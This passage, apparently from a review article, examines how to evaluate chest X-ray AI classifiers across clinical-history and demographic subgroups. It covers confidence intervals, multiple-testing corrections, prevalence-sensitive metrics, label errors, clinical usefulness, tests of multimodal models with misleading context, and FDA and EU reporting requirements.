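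Some uses of a subgroup result don't require a causal claim, however. A doctor can use the measured rate at which flags are correct for patients with a certain history, whatever the cause of that rate, as long as the hospital's patients resemble those in the test. A finding that the model missed disease in 25% of one racial group and 19% of another is also valid as a description of who was missed. Fixing the gap, assigning blame for it or predicting it at another hospital requires assumptions. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using their controlled comparisons alongside ordinary subgroup results.

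Selection into the dataset is a harder problem for both kinds of audit. According to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, the Boston data include race and insurance only for patients who had been admitted to intensive care. Wang and colleagues' strata include only people with an earlier discharge summary. If selection depends on both disease and group membership, a model can be well calibrated for every group in the data but poorly calibrated for people outside it. Pfohl and colleagues show that auditors can't detect this without knowing how the selection worked.

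### Why demographic audits are still needed

A performance gap between demographic groups still harms patients when a clinical factor explains it. If a hospital uses a model to decide whose X-ray a radiologist reads first, patients whom the model wrongly calls healthy wait longer. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal across age, sex and race even where prevalence differs, because the group with more missed disease is still at a disadvantage. A developer who learns that chest drains caused a sex gap knows what to fix, but this knowledge does not help the patients whose disease the model missed.

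A patient's recorded history also depends on access to care. Someone who could not afford to see a doctor may have heart failure that is missing from earlier notes, and a text classifier could place that person in the lowest-risk quarter for edema. A doctor who relied on that classification could be far too reassured when the imaging model does not flag the patient's X-ray.

Unequal diagnosis can affect the labels too. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite evidence that doctors underdiagnose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease, more often in Black patients than in white patients. They also note that nobody had checked whether the software that extracts labels from reports works equally well for all groups. If radiologists or software miss more disease in one group, a model that makes the same mistakes will look accurate for that group. Demographic and clinical audits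 cannot reveal this without more reliable labels.

Demographic groups are less useful for deciding how to interpret an individual result. A history of heart failure is a more direct reason to read a score differently than race is. Race is a broad and partly social category, and people may describe their race differently over time. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to separate thresholds for each racial group partly for this reason and partly because thresholds are difficult to set for small groups.

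### Crossing clinical and demographic groups

Researchers could combine the two approaches by measuring performance for each demographic group within each clinical stratum. Suppose a model's sensitivity for edema is 24.6% in low-risk patients and 52.1% in high-risk patients, and is the same for everyone within a stratum. These sensitivities come from the lowest- and highest-risk quarters at Wang and colleagues' global threshold, but the shares of cases in this table are invented.

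| | Edema cases that are low-risk | Edema cases that are high-risk | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 80% | 47% |
| Group B | 60% | 40% | 36% |

A demographic audit would find a gap of 11 percentage points, and splitting each demographic group by prior risk would show that the gap comes entirely from the groups' different mixes of risk. If group B also had lower sensitivity than group A among patients with similar histories, the mix could not fully explain the gap, and the auditor should check the images, the labels and the quality of the records. Splitting the groups can also reveal a gap that the overall figures hide, for example if one group has more high-risk cases but the model misses a larger share of that group's cases at every level of risk.

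The same table should include how common the finding is in each cell. If, in the lowest-risk quarter, 3% of insured patients but 8% of uninsured patients had edema, the estimate of prior risk would be too low for the uninsured, perhaps because their earlier illnesses were never recorded. Comparing the image model's AUROC between groups would not reveal this fault in the strata.

The main obstacle is the small number of patients. If 3% of the roughly 5,200 X-rays in Wang and colleagues' lowest-risk quarter show edema, there are about 156 cases. With the racial mix that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report for the Boston data, about 29 would be in Black patients and five in Asian patients.

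## How certain a subgroup result is

Splitting a test set leaves fewer patients in each group, and the precision of an AUROC depends mostly on how many of them have the finding. Sorting patients by prior risk puts few patients with the finding in the low-risk group. Wang and colleagues' model had its highest AUROC in the lowest-risk quarter for 10 of 13 findings, but those AUROCs were also calculated from the fewest patients with the finding. A more accurate text classifier would put even fewer of these patients in that quarter.

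### Standard errors and the number of positives

The standard error of an AUROC describes how much it would vary between random test sets of the same size. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with P positives and N negatives,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N).

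Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above the same negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one positive scores above two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as A / (2 − A) and 2A² / (1 + A). The table applies the formula to an AUROC of 0.75 with 5,000 negatives.

| Positives | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.57–0.93 |
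| 40 | 0.045 | 0.66–0.84 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.69–0.81 |
| 400 | 0.014 | 0.72–0.78 |

With 40 positives, doubling the negatives to 10,000 would leave the standard error at 0.045. When positives are rare, SE² is close to (Q₂ − A²) / P, so only more positives reduce the standard error. An interval of 0.75 ± 0.05 requires about 124 positives, or about 12,400 X-rays at 1% prevalence.

Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.628 for fracture in the lowest-risk quarter, with an interval of 0.545 to 0.709. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.042 and, by the formula, about 50 fractures among roughly 5,200 X-rays. The same calculation gives about 140 fractures in the middle half and 180 in the highest-risk quarter. The total of 370 matches the overall fracture rate of 1.8%, so the published intervals appear to be ordinary 95% intervals, not widened to account for the number of findings.

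### Choosing groups and counting patients

Evaluators should choose the cut points between groups before they see the model's results. Anyone who tries several cut points and reports the largest gap will often find a gap by chance. Wang and colleagues used the same 25%, 50% and 25% split for every finding, so they had little opportunity to do this. But they calculated the cut points from the test set, so a patient's group depends on which other patients are in the test set. Fixed probability cut points, such as 3% and 20%, would mean the same thing at another hospital, although some groups might be very small.

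The Hanley-McNeil formula also treats every image as independent, but hospital patients often have several X-rays. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, examined 29,083 MIMIC-CXR images, one per admission. Patients had 2.78 images on average, and one had 68. When the team labeled images by each admission's diagnosis codes, about 1,030 images from only 518 patients were positive for primary lung cancer.

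If the 50 low-risk fracture images came from 25 patients with two nearly identical X-rays each, they would provide about as much information as 25 images, and the confidence interval would widen to roughly 0.51 to 0.75.

Bootstrapping can give a confidence interval for the AUROC that accounts for repeated X-rays of the same patient. The evaluator draws a random sample from the test set with replacement, recalculates the AUROC, repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To account for the repeated X-rays, the evaluator samples patients instead of individual images and keeps all of each patient's images, as Bui and colleagues did in one of their tests. Wang and colleagues drew 10,000 samples, keeping the numbers of positives and negatives fixed, but they do not describe grouping images by patient, so their intervals are probably too narrow.

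Sutariya and Petersen avoided the problem in their Boston audit by keeping one X-ray per patient. They chose it from the patient's images with the most disease labels, so their sample probably overrepresents days when patients were especially ill.

### DeLong and bootstrap intervals

DeLong's method is a faster alternative to bootstrapping. For each positive, it finds the share of negatives with lower scores, and for each negative, the share of positives with higher scores. The variance of the AUROC is then

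variance of the positives' shares / P + variance of the negatives' shares / N.

For the ten invented patients scored earlier for pleural effusion, the variance is 0.0556 / 4 + 0.0417 / 6 ≈ 0.021, so the standard error is about 0.14. The 95% interval around the AUROC of 0.83 would run from 0.55 to 1.12, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Sutariya and Petersen's software, meval, therefore switches to Newcombe's method for groups of 50 or fewer and for groups with perfect separation.

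*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) tested how often different kinds of confidence interval contain the true value, using 24 imaging tasks and 19 models for each type of task. The sample size needed for reliable intervals ranged from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the metric and the method. A bootstrap interval for a very small subgroup can therefore be misleading even with thousands of resamples, because they all reuse the same few positive cases.

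### Testing the difference between strata

Checking for overlap between two groups' intervals is a poor test of whether the groups differ. If the groups share no patients, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is smaller than SE₁ + SE₂. The intervals can therefore overlap even when the difference is significant. The table shows approximate intervals for two of Wang and colleagues' findings, calculated from their published results.

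| | Pleural other | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest-risk quarter | 0.837 (0.787–0.884) | 0.854 (0.812–0.892) |
| AUROC, highest-risk quarter | 0.759 (0.710–0.805) | 0.778 (0.752–0.801) |
| Fall in AUROC | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| 95% interval for the fall | 0.010 to 0.146 | 0.029 to 0.123 |
| Interval corrected for 13 findings | −0.022 to 0.178 | 0.007 to 0.145 |

The two falls are almost equal, but only the fall for consolidation remains significant after correction. The estimate for "pleural other" is less precise, mainly because the finding is rarer.

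Thirteen independent tests at the 5% level have a 49% chance of producing at least one false positive, so a correction is necessary. Wang and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below about 0.0038. Their 10,000 bootstrap samples are useful because only about 19 of them lie beyond each limit of a corrected interval, and with 1,000 samples there would be about two. The correction covers the 13 findings but not the comparisons across metrics, networks and ways of grouping patients.

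Meval uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/13, the next with 0.05/12 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It limits false positives as strictly as Bonferroni does but can detect more real differences. It would not change the result for "pleural other". That p-value, about 0.02, is the eighth smallest, so it would have to be below 0.05/6, or 0.008.

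To reduce the number of tests, meval compares each group with its complement instead of with every other group, so ten separate strata need ten tests instead of 45. When several properties define a group, the complement differs in all of them. For example, meval compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This leaves out younger men and older women, and the test cannot show whether age or sex explains a difference.

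Meval tests each difference by permutation. It shuffles the group labels many times, recalculates the difference each time and checks how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. It also divides each difference by its estimated standard error (studentization). Without this step, the test could be misleading when the groups differ in prevalence, because shuffling evens out the prevalence and the shuffled differences can then vary more or less than the real one would by chance.

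### Metrics that change with prevalence or sample size

Some metrics differ between strata even when the model works equally well in each, for example when it has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% in two strata with different prevalences.

| | Prevalence 3% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value (precision) | 24% | 81% |
| F1 score | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Precision gain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
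| Recall gain | 0.97 | 0.57 |

The F1 score nearly doubles although the model's error rates are the same. The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall (sensitivity), has the same problem. A model that guesses at random has an area of about 0.03 in the first stratum and 0.30 in the second.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that choosing models by precision-recall area can also favor high-prevalence groups. They simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made small random changes to the scores, keeping the best version each time. AUROC rose in both groups when they selected by AUROC, but fell in the low-prevalence group when they selected by precision-recall area. On real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups' prevalences were similar but showed the predicted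 bias where they differed more.

Sutariya and Petersen replace this area with the area under the precision-recall-gain curve. With prevalence π,

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision),

and recall gain has the same form. Precision gain equals 1 minus the false-positive rate divided by the sensitivity, so it does not depend on prevalence. But recall gain does, as the table shows, so the area is still not fully comparable. It can also be undefined in small strata. With 50 fractures in 5,200 X-rays, this happens if the highest-scoring image shows a fracture, because the curve then starts at a recall of at least 2%, above the prevalence of 1%. Meval offers a partial area for such cases.

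AUROC is simpler to compare because it does not change with prevalence, as long as the score distributions for positives and for negatives stay the same. Fytas, Selby and colleagues chose it over F1 for this reason in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026).

Measured calibration error tends to be higher in smaller samples. Even a perfectly calibrated model has gaps between predicted and observed rates, because observed rates vary by chance. If its predictions are all near 30%, the average gap is about 0.016 with 520 patients in each score range and 0.051 with 52. This upward bias affects both the adaptive calibration error that Wang and colleagues use and the more common expected calibration error, which uses score ranges of equal width. Chance alone is unlikely to explain their calibration errors for edema, 0.024 and 0.065, because those strata contain thousands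 of X-rays.

In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) developed a calibration measure that is less sensitive to group size. Measures of this kind square each gap between predicted and observed risk, subtract the amount expected from chance, average the results and take the square root.

### Label errors that depend on history

Confidence intervals account for chance in which patients were sampled, but not for wrong labels. If radiologists report a finding differently when they know a patient's history, a larger test set will narrow the interval without removing the resulting error.

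*VisualCheXbert* compared radiology reports for 500 Stanford X-rays with the majority reading of radiologists who saw only the image. In 65 cases, the report included an effusion that the majority reading did not. The same happened with edema in 49 cases. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements found that reports often described a "trace residual" effusion because their writers had seen earlier images. The remaining fluid was too faint for radiologists without those images to count it as an effusion.

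History can also lead radiologists to leave findings out of their reports. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* attributes most disagreements between reports and images to findings that needed no action, including those that had not changed since the last X-ray. In the Stanford sample, 101 images showed an enlarged heart that the report label missed. *VisualCheXbert* notes that intensive-care reports often mention an enlarged heart only when something important has changed.

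Both errors would tend to lower the measured AUROC in high-risk patients. Suppose a model's true AUROC for effusion is 0.942 in every stratum, but some high-risk positives have so little fluid that their scores resemble those of negatives. If these make up 15% of the positives, the measured AUROC will be

0.85 × 0.942 + 0.15 × 0.50 ≈ 0.876,

which is the value that Wang and colleagues found in the highest-risk quarter. In the Stanford sample, at least 38% of reported effusions were not in the image labels, because only 104 images were positive for effusion. Some of those reports were hedged, and Wang and colleagues would have counted them as negative. Even so, history-dependent labels could plausibly explain a large part of the gap for effusion.

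Fytas and colleagues collected separate image and report labels for 650 X-rays from Cambridge. The radiologists who read the images did not have the patients' clinical history. Of the 148 cases of consolidation in the reports, 93 were not labelled positive from the images. The radiologist who settled disagreements attributed many of them to the missing history. Across the models Fytas and colleagues tested, the average AUROC for consolidation was 0.77 with image labels and 0.71 with report labels. This difference is almost as large as the 0.076 gap between the lowest- and highest-risk quarters in Wang and colleagues' study.

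None of these studies compared label errors in patients with and without a history of the finding, so the evidence for history-dependent error is indirect. Many errors probably occurred simply because the labelling software misread the report. Two experts checked 120 MIMIC-CXR labels for Rafferty and colleagues, and one disagreed with 58 and the other with 49. At least one expert disagreed with 71 of the labels, and the original report supported the expert in 61 of those cases.

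Small differences in label error can change a subgroup result. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) examined scores that predict reoffending and found that label errors of 3% to 4% could reverse a conclusion about whether a score was equally well calibrated across racial groups.

Radiologists could test directly whether label errors depend on clinical history by relabeling X-rays from each stratum, but only with enough cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive label rates of 15% and 5%, they would need to check about 140 positive labels per stratum. The lowest-risk quarter has too few fractures for this.

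### What a non-significant difference leaves open

The AUROC for fracture was 0.032 higher in the highest-risk quarter than in the lowest, but the difference was not significant. Its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with either a fall as large as the significant one for support devices or a considerable improvement. With so few fractures, the true difference would have to be about 0.13 for an uncorrected test to detect it 80% of the time, or about 0.18 after the Bonferroni correction.

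Bui and colleagues found that adding features from an image network to patients' earlier diagnoses raised the average AUROC from 0.713 to 0.730, but the gain was not significant (p = 0.08). They conclude that this result does not establish that the image helps, but does not rule out a benefit.

To show that a model works about equally well in two strata, an evaluator must set the largest acceptable difference in advance and then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit. With a limit of 0.05, even the pneumonia result narrowly fails, because AUROC fell by 0.015 with an approximate interval from a fall of 0.056 to a rise of 0.026. For fracture, each stratum would need at least 280 positives. At a prevalence of 1%, the low-risk stratum would need about 28,000 X-rays, more than Wang and colleagues' entire test set.

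## When to rely on a model, and what should be reported

Wang and colleagues suggest that chest X-ray models may be most useful for low-risk patients, where they can draw attention to unexpected findings, and less reliable when doctors already suspect the finding. Their results support this for some findings and uses, but the suggestion goes beyond what they measured because they defined risk groups without considering the symptoms that led to the X-ray. A patient in the lowest-risk quarter for pleural effusion may have arrived with breathlessness for which an effusion is the obvious explanation.

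### Unexpected findings in low-risk patients

An alert for unexpected findings is useful only if enough of its flags are right. The table gives estimated results for the lowest-risk quarter, about 5,190 X-rays, when Wang and colleagues applied the same threshold to everyone.

| Finding | Cases | Cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 360 | 140 | 80 | 65% |
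| Pneumothorax | 76 | 20 | 133 | 13% |
| Lung lesion | 44 | 2 | 98 | 2% |

The study does not list these counts. The number of effusions follows from the prevalence of about 7% estimated earlier, and the other two counts come from the published confidence limits. Each bootstrap sample contained the same number of cases, so every limit for sensitivity should be a whole number of cases divided by that number. The published limits fit totals of 76 and 44.

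For effusion, the model does what Wang and colleagues suggest. Most of its flags in low-risk patients are right, although it misses three in five effusions. For pneumothorax, about one flag in eight is right. That may still be worthwhile, since a radiologist can check a flag quickly and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. For lung lesions, the model found two of 44 and raised about 100 false alarms. Lowering the threshold would not help much. With a local threshold set at 5% false positives, the model finds about five lesions and raises more than 250 false alarms. Finding an unexpected lung tumor is one of the most valuable uses of an X-ray, and this model is almost no help with that in low-risk patients.

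AUROC does little to show whether most of a model's flags are right. The model's AUROC for lung lesion was higher in the lowest-risk quarter of patients than in the highest-risk quarter, but a rare finding requires much better discrimination for most flags to be right.

### Ordering a worklist

When a department uses flags to decide which X-rays to read first, a radiologist still reads a missed case, but later. The table compares three ways of setting thresholds for effusion in 1,000 X-rays with the same mix of risk groups as the test set. It assumes effusion rates of 7%, 19.5% and 46% in the three groups. These rates imply an overall specificity of 95.0% at the global threshold, which fits the published results.

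| Thresholds | Lowest-risk effusions flagged | Middle-risk effusions flagged | Highest-risk effusions flagged | All effusions flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 7 | 53 | 79 | 140 | 39 |
| Local, 95% specificity in each group | 11 | 57 | 51 | 120 | 39 |
| Local for the lowest-risk quarter only | 11 | 53 | 79 | 144 | 47 |

(Some totals differ by one because of rounding.)

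With local thresholds in every group, the model detects 20 fewer effusions for the same number of false alarms. It moves about nine more low- and middle-risk effusions to the front of the queue, but about 29 fewer high-risk ones. A department should accept this only if finding an unexpected effusion early is worth more than three times as much as finding an expected one early. That could be true in some hospitals, since the team caring for a patient with known effusions may already be looking for another.

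Changing the threshold only for the lowest-risk quarter is a better option. It finds four to five more effusions per 1,000 X-rays and adds about eight false alarms, so more than a third of the additional flags are correct. It would not reduce the number of effusions found in high-risk patients, although the extra flags would delay the other X-rays slightly.

The benefit depends on the finding. For edema, by the earlier estimate, only about one in five of the extra flags would be right.

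### Ruling out and confirming an effusion

As with edema, if the model doesn't flag an image at 95% specificity, that is only weak evidence against an effusion. It lowers the probability from 7% to about 4% in the lowest-risk quarter and from 46% to 23% in the highest.

Ruling out disease requires a lower threshold. Under the bell-curve approximation used earlier, a threshold that catches 95% of effusions within each group would leave unflagged about 72% of low-risk patients without an effusion, but only about 50% of high-risk patients without one. An unflagged patient would then have about a 0.5% chance of an effusion in the lowest-risk quarter and about an 8% chance in the highest. This use best fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion. The figures extend the published results to thresholds the team did not test, so a hospital would need to check them on its own patients. Even when an effusion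 is ruled out, someone would still have to check the X-ray for other findings.

The pattern partly reverses when the model is used to confirm a suspicion, as it did for edema. At the global threshold, 82% of effusion flags are correct in the highest-risk quarter of patients, compared with 65% in the lowest, mainly because effusions are much more common among high-risk patients.

Whether 82% is high enough depends on the next clinical step. It may justify an ultrasound scan, but a doctor would want more certainty before putting a needle into the chest. The stricter local threshold raises the figure to about 88%, but the model then misses 56% of the effusions in that group.

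A hospital could avoid the problem by sending every high-risk patient straight to a radiologist. Bissoto and colleagues recommend this kind of deferral for groups in which a model performs poorly, and they recommend monitoring those groups separately. For effusion, deferring the highest-risk quarter of X-rays would mean not using the model on half of the effusions.

### What a model adds to the history

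An accurate model adds little if the doctor could have reached the same answer from the patient's history. Added value is the improvement in decisions, or in accuracy, when someone who already knows the history also sees the model's output.

Suppose a doctor knows only a patient's risk group and orders an ultrasound scan if the probability of an effusion is above a cut-off of 30%. The doctor scans every high-risk patient and no low-risk ones. After seeing the model's flags, the doctor also scans the flagged low-risk patients and no longer scans the unflagged high-risk ones.

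Net benefit measures the value of this change. It is the number of effusions the doctor scans, minus a penalty for each unnecessary scan. A doctor who scans when the chance of an effusion reaches 30% is willing to accept seven unnecessary scans to find three effusions, so the penalty is 3/7 of an effusion per unnecessary scan. At a cut-off of 10%, the penalty is 1/9. The table shows the gain from the model's flags per 1,000 patients in each group, at the global threshold.

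| Risk group | Gain if the doctor acts at 10% | Gain if the doctor acts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-risk quarter | 26 | 21 |
| Middle half | 0 | 92 |
| Highest-risk quarter | 0 | 59 |

If the doctor scans patients whose probability of an effusion is at least 30%, the model adds almost three times as much in the highest-risk quarter as in the lowest, despite its lower AUROC there. At a 10% threshold, it adds nothing in the highest-risk quarter, because even unflagged patients have a 23% probability and the doctor scans everyone anyway. It also adds nothing in the middle half, where the probability for unflagged patients is about 10.3%, only just above the threshold. A model is therefore not always most useful in the group where its AUROC is highest. It helps most when its output can change whether the doctor acts.

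Real doctors know much more about a patient than a risk group, and they can look at the X-ray. Properly measuring the value a model adds requires an experiment in which doctors read the same kinds of cases with and without the model, and with and without the clinical history. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analyzed such an experiment, with 140 radiologists, 324 patients and 15 findings. In it, 107 radiologists read 30 cases with AI predictions and 30 others without, and had the clinical history for half of each set. The other 33 read 60 cases under all four combinations of AI and history.

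Yu and colleagues found that AI helped some radiologists and made others less accurate. The radiologists gave each finding a probability from 0 to 100, and the study measured how far this was from a reference probability. The effect of AI ranged across radiologists from an improvement of 1.4 points to a deterioration of 1.3. Experience, a specialty in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. The study combined readings with and without patient history, so its results don't show whether AI helps less when radiologists know the history.

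Weaker radiologists did not reliably benefit more from AI. A simple comparison suggested that they did, because a radiologist who does badly on a case by chance will usually do better on the next attempt, with or without AI. The link was no longer significant once Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another.

The AI's accuracy mattered more. Wrong predictions made the radiologists' answers worse over all findings combined and for half of the individual findings. This is a reason to tell radiologists how often a model is wrong in each clinical group. Among patients without an effusion in the Boston data, the model falsely flagged 13% of those at high risk and 1.6% of those at low risk. A radiologist who knows that a high-risk patient has had effusions before may find a false flag especially convincing. The combined results don't show whether this happened.

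Clinical history seems to help radiologists. A 2021 systematic review by Castillo and colleagues, cited in *The Impact of Auxiliary Patient Data on Automated Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Nicolson, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), found that clinical information improved the accuracy and clinical relevance of radiologists' reports and their confidence in them. A fair comparison between a model and a radiologist should therefore give the radiologist the history. Otherwise, the model may appear to add something that an ordinary request form would have supplied.

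### Giving the model the history

One response is to give the model the patient's history too. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* describes CaMCheX, which combines all the images from an examination with the reason for the scan and the patient's vital signs. The study tested each input on 26 labels for the Boston X-rays. Mean average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the labels.

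| Input | AUROC | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 0.745 | 0.268 |
| One image | 0.837 | 0.346 |
| All images | 0.859 | 0.392 |
| All images and reason for the scan | 0.903 | 0.551 |
| All images, reason for the scan and vital signs | 0.916 | 0.576 |

Adding the reason for the scan to the images raises AUROC from 0.859 to 0.903, which cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 14.1% to 9.7%. For a doctor who has already read the request form, the relevant gain is from adding the images to the text, which raises AUROC from 0.745 to 0.903. An earlier comparison of this kind by Bui and colleagues found only a small and uncertain gain from adding an image to the past diagnoses of patients who might have lung cancer.

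Some of the gain may not reflect better diagnosis. Knowing the reason for the scan helps a model rank patients across risk groups, which raises the pooled AUROC even if the model is no better at reading the images. The text and the labels also come from the same radiology reports, so the model may predict what the radiologist wrote without being more accurate about the patient. CaMCheX also did well on a smaller test set with manual labels (AUROC 0.904, compared with 0.836 for the best competing system). This reduces the concern about labeling software, but not the concern that radiologists' expectations influence the labels.

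Nicolson and colleagues tested a wider range of information in CXRMate-ED, a model that writes X-ray reports. They linked 46,106 patients' X-rays to emergency department records and compared the model's reports with radiologists' reports for 958 examinations. One of their measures, CheXbert-F1, uses a scale from 0 to 100 to measure how closely the findings in the two reports agree.

| Input | CheXbert-F1 |
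|---|---|
| Images | 30.1 |
| Images and triage data | 31.3 |
| Images and history section of the report | 31.7 |
| Images and the patient's usual medicines | 32.1 |
| Images and reason for the scan | 32.8 |
| Images and all four | 32.5 |

The gains are small, and on this measure all four sources together did no better than the reason for the scan alone. Removing any one source made no significant difference, so the sources probably contain much of the same information. AUROC was higher for 10 of 14 labels with all four.

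One example shows why such gains are hard to interpret. The model correctly reported mild pulmonary edema only after it received the patient's records, which mentioned congestive heart failure and the diuretic furosemide. Nicolson and colleagues present this as a benefit, but the doctors already knew this history, and the model might have written the same sentence about a similar patient with clear lungs. Its report also described an opacity that had "resolved from prior study", although the model had received no earlier study. The team analyzed eight examinations in detail, and the records helped the model in two and misled it in two. These numbers don't show how often either happens, because the team chose two examples of each kind of outcome.

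*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models that read images and text by giving them deliberately misleading context. For each of 240 Boston cases, a radiologist confirmed the main finding, chose a plausible wrong one, and prepared versions of the reason for the scan, an earlier report and a preliminary note that pointed to the wrong finding. The models had to choose one of 12 answers and could not abstain. The table gives their average accuracy, calculated from the published results.

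| Context given with the image | Accuracy with genuine context | Accuracy with misleading context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | |
| Reason for the scan | 29.9% | 18.2% |
| Earlier report | 33.2% | 13.3% |
| Preliminary note | 66.2% | 9.3% |

The genuine preliminary notes came from the report on the same X-ray and effectively gave the models the answer, so the other two rows are more informative. A genuine reason for the scan raised accuracy by about six points, and a misleading one lowered it by about five and a half. On these figures, providing the reason for the scan improves average accuracy if it suggests the correct answer at least half the time, as it probably does on real request forms.

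However, average accuracy is a poor guide to the danger of misleading notes. When such a note made the models change a correct answer, they chose the finding it suggested in 85% of cases. If a doctor wrongly suspects pneumonia, writes that on the request form and gets "pneumonia" back from the model, the doctor may take it as independent confirmation. The model would therefore be least useful as a check when the doctor is wrong.

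Lee and colleagues emphasize how often models changed answers that were correct from the image alone. When the reason for the scan was added, models changed 46% of these answers if the text was misleading, but also 31% if it was genuine. Much of the switching therefore reflects general instability. Some of the original correct answers were also lucky guesses, since accuracy from images alone ranged from 8% to 36% and random guessing among 12 options would give 8%.

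The results also depend on the prompt. In a small test, warning GPT-5.5 about possible conflicts between text and image reduced the number of times misleading text changed its answer. One radiologist prepared all the cases and a second checked only 51 of them, and newer models may be less affected by misleading text. Despite these limits, the experiment shows that developers of models that use the history should report separate results for cases in which the history suggests the wrong answer, such as patients with an unexpected effusion or with a long history of effusions and a clear X-ray. Showing the doctor an image-only score beside the combined one would also reduce the risk of counting the history twice.

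### What regulators and guidelines ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its main proposals for medical AI in January 2025 in a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers a product from design to monitoring after sale. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the draft recommends that makers document how they validated performance and managed risks, address bias, and explain the software's limitations in its labeling.

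The FDA does not appear to have finalized the draft guidance yet. Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device center, said it plans to issue a final version, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA's list of planned guidance puts the final version on the B-list, the lower of two priority levels. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

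MedTech Dive also reports that developers must train AI on data that reflect the intended population. For many products, that population includes people with different clinical histories, so the principle covers history as well as age, sex and race. But representative data do not guarantee separate results for each group. The prostate MRI study included men under active surveillance, and its overall AUROC did not show the tool's weakness in that group.

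Public information about approved devices rarely includes even demographic results. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review that found that fewer than 19% of FDA-approved AI devices reported on age subgroups, fewer than 4% on race or ethnicity and fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors. The FDA had approved 1,247 such devices by May 2025, 523 of them in the previous two years. The review's figures do not cover clinical history, so they do not show how often makers report results for groups such as patients with previous disease.

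Guidelines for researchers also call for more detailed reporting. TRIPOD+AI covers studies of prediction models, and Bissoto and colleagues list it among the guidelines that stress detailed subgroup analysis. STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, which include most evaluations of X-ray classifiers. A general request for subgroup results leaves researchers to choose the subgroups, and age and sex are the easiest because nearly every dataset contains them. If guidelines gave earlier disease, current treatment, the reason for the scan and the place of care as examples, researchers would be less likely to overlook them.

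The European Union's AI Act is another reason to report results by context. Article 13 requires makers of high-risk systems to enable users to "interpret outputs correctly and use the system appropriately", as Bissoto and colleagues quote it. A doctor can hardly interpret a flag for effusion correctly without knowing that the probability of effusion is 65% in one flagged patient and 82% in another. Other articles require human oversight and monitoring after sale, and a hospital could do both separately for each clinical group.

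The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers changes that makers plan in advance. Such a plan might let a maker adjust thresholds for particular patient groups after approval, if it had described the method and tests beforehand. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Tests with misleading histories would be relevant to any such device that reads a patient's notes along with the image.

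### A results table for pleural effusion

A maker or researcher could report most of what a doctor needs in one short table. This example uses Wang and colleagues' results for effusion at the global threshold. The ranges in parentheses are their published confidence intervals, rounded. The share of patients with an effusion, the overall sensitivity and the probabilities in the last two rows are estimates.

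| Pleural effusion | Lowest-risk quarter | Middle half | Highest-risk quarter | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 5,190 | 10,390 | 5,190 | 20,770 |
| Share with an effusion | 7% | 20% | 46% | 23% |
| AUROC | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.88 (0.87–0.89) | 0.92 (0.92–0.93) |
| Sensitivity | 39% (31–47%) | 55% (51–59%) | 69% (66–73%) | 61% |
| Specificity | 98% (98–99%) | 96% (95–96%) | 87% (86–88%) | 95% |
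| Probability of an effusion after a flag | 65% | 76% | 82% | 78% |
| Probability of an effusion without a flag | 4% | 10% | 23% | 11% |

The last two rows are the most useful at the bedside. A doctor who relied on the column for all patients would put an unflagged patient's chance of an effusion at 11%, more than twice the estimate for a low-risk patient and less than half the estimate for a high-risk one. These probabilities apply only where effusions are about as common as they were in this test. A hospital with fewer effusions in each group should recalculate the probabilities from the sensitivity and specificity, and check that those two figures hold for its own patients.

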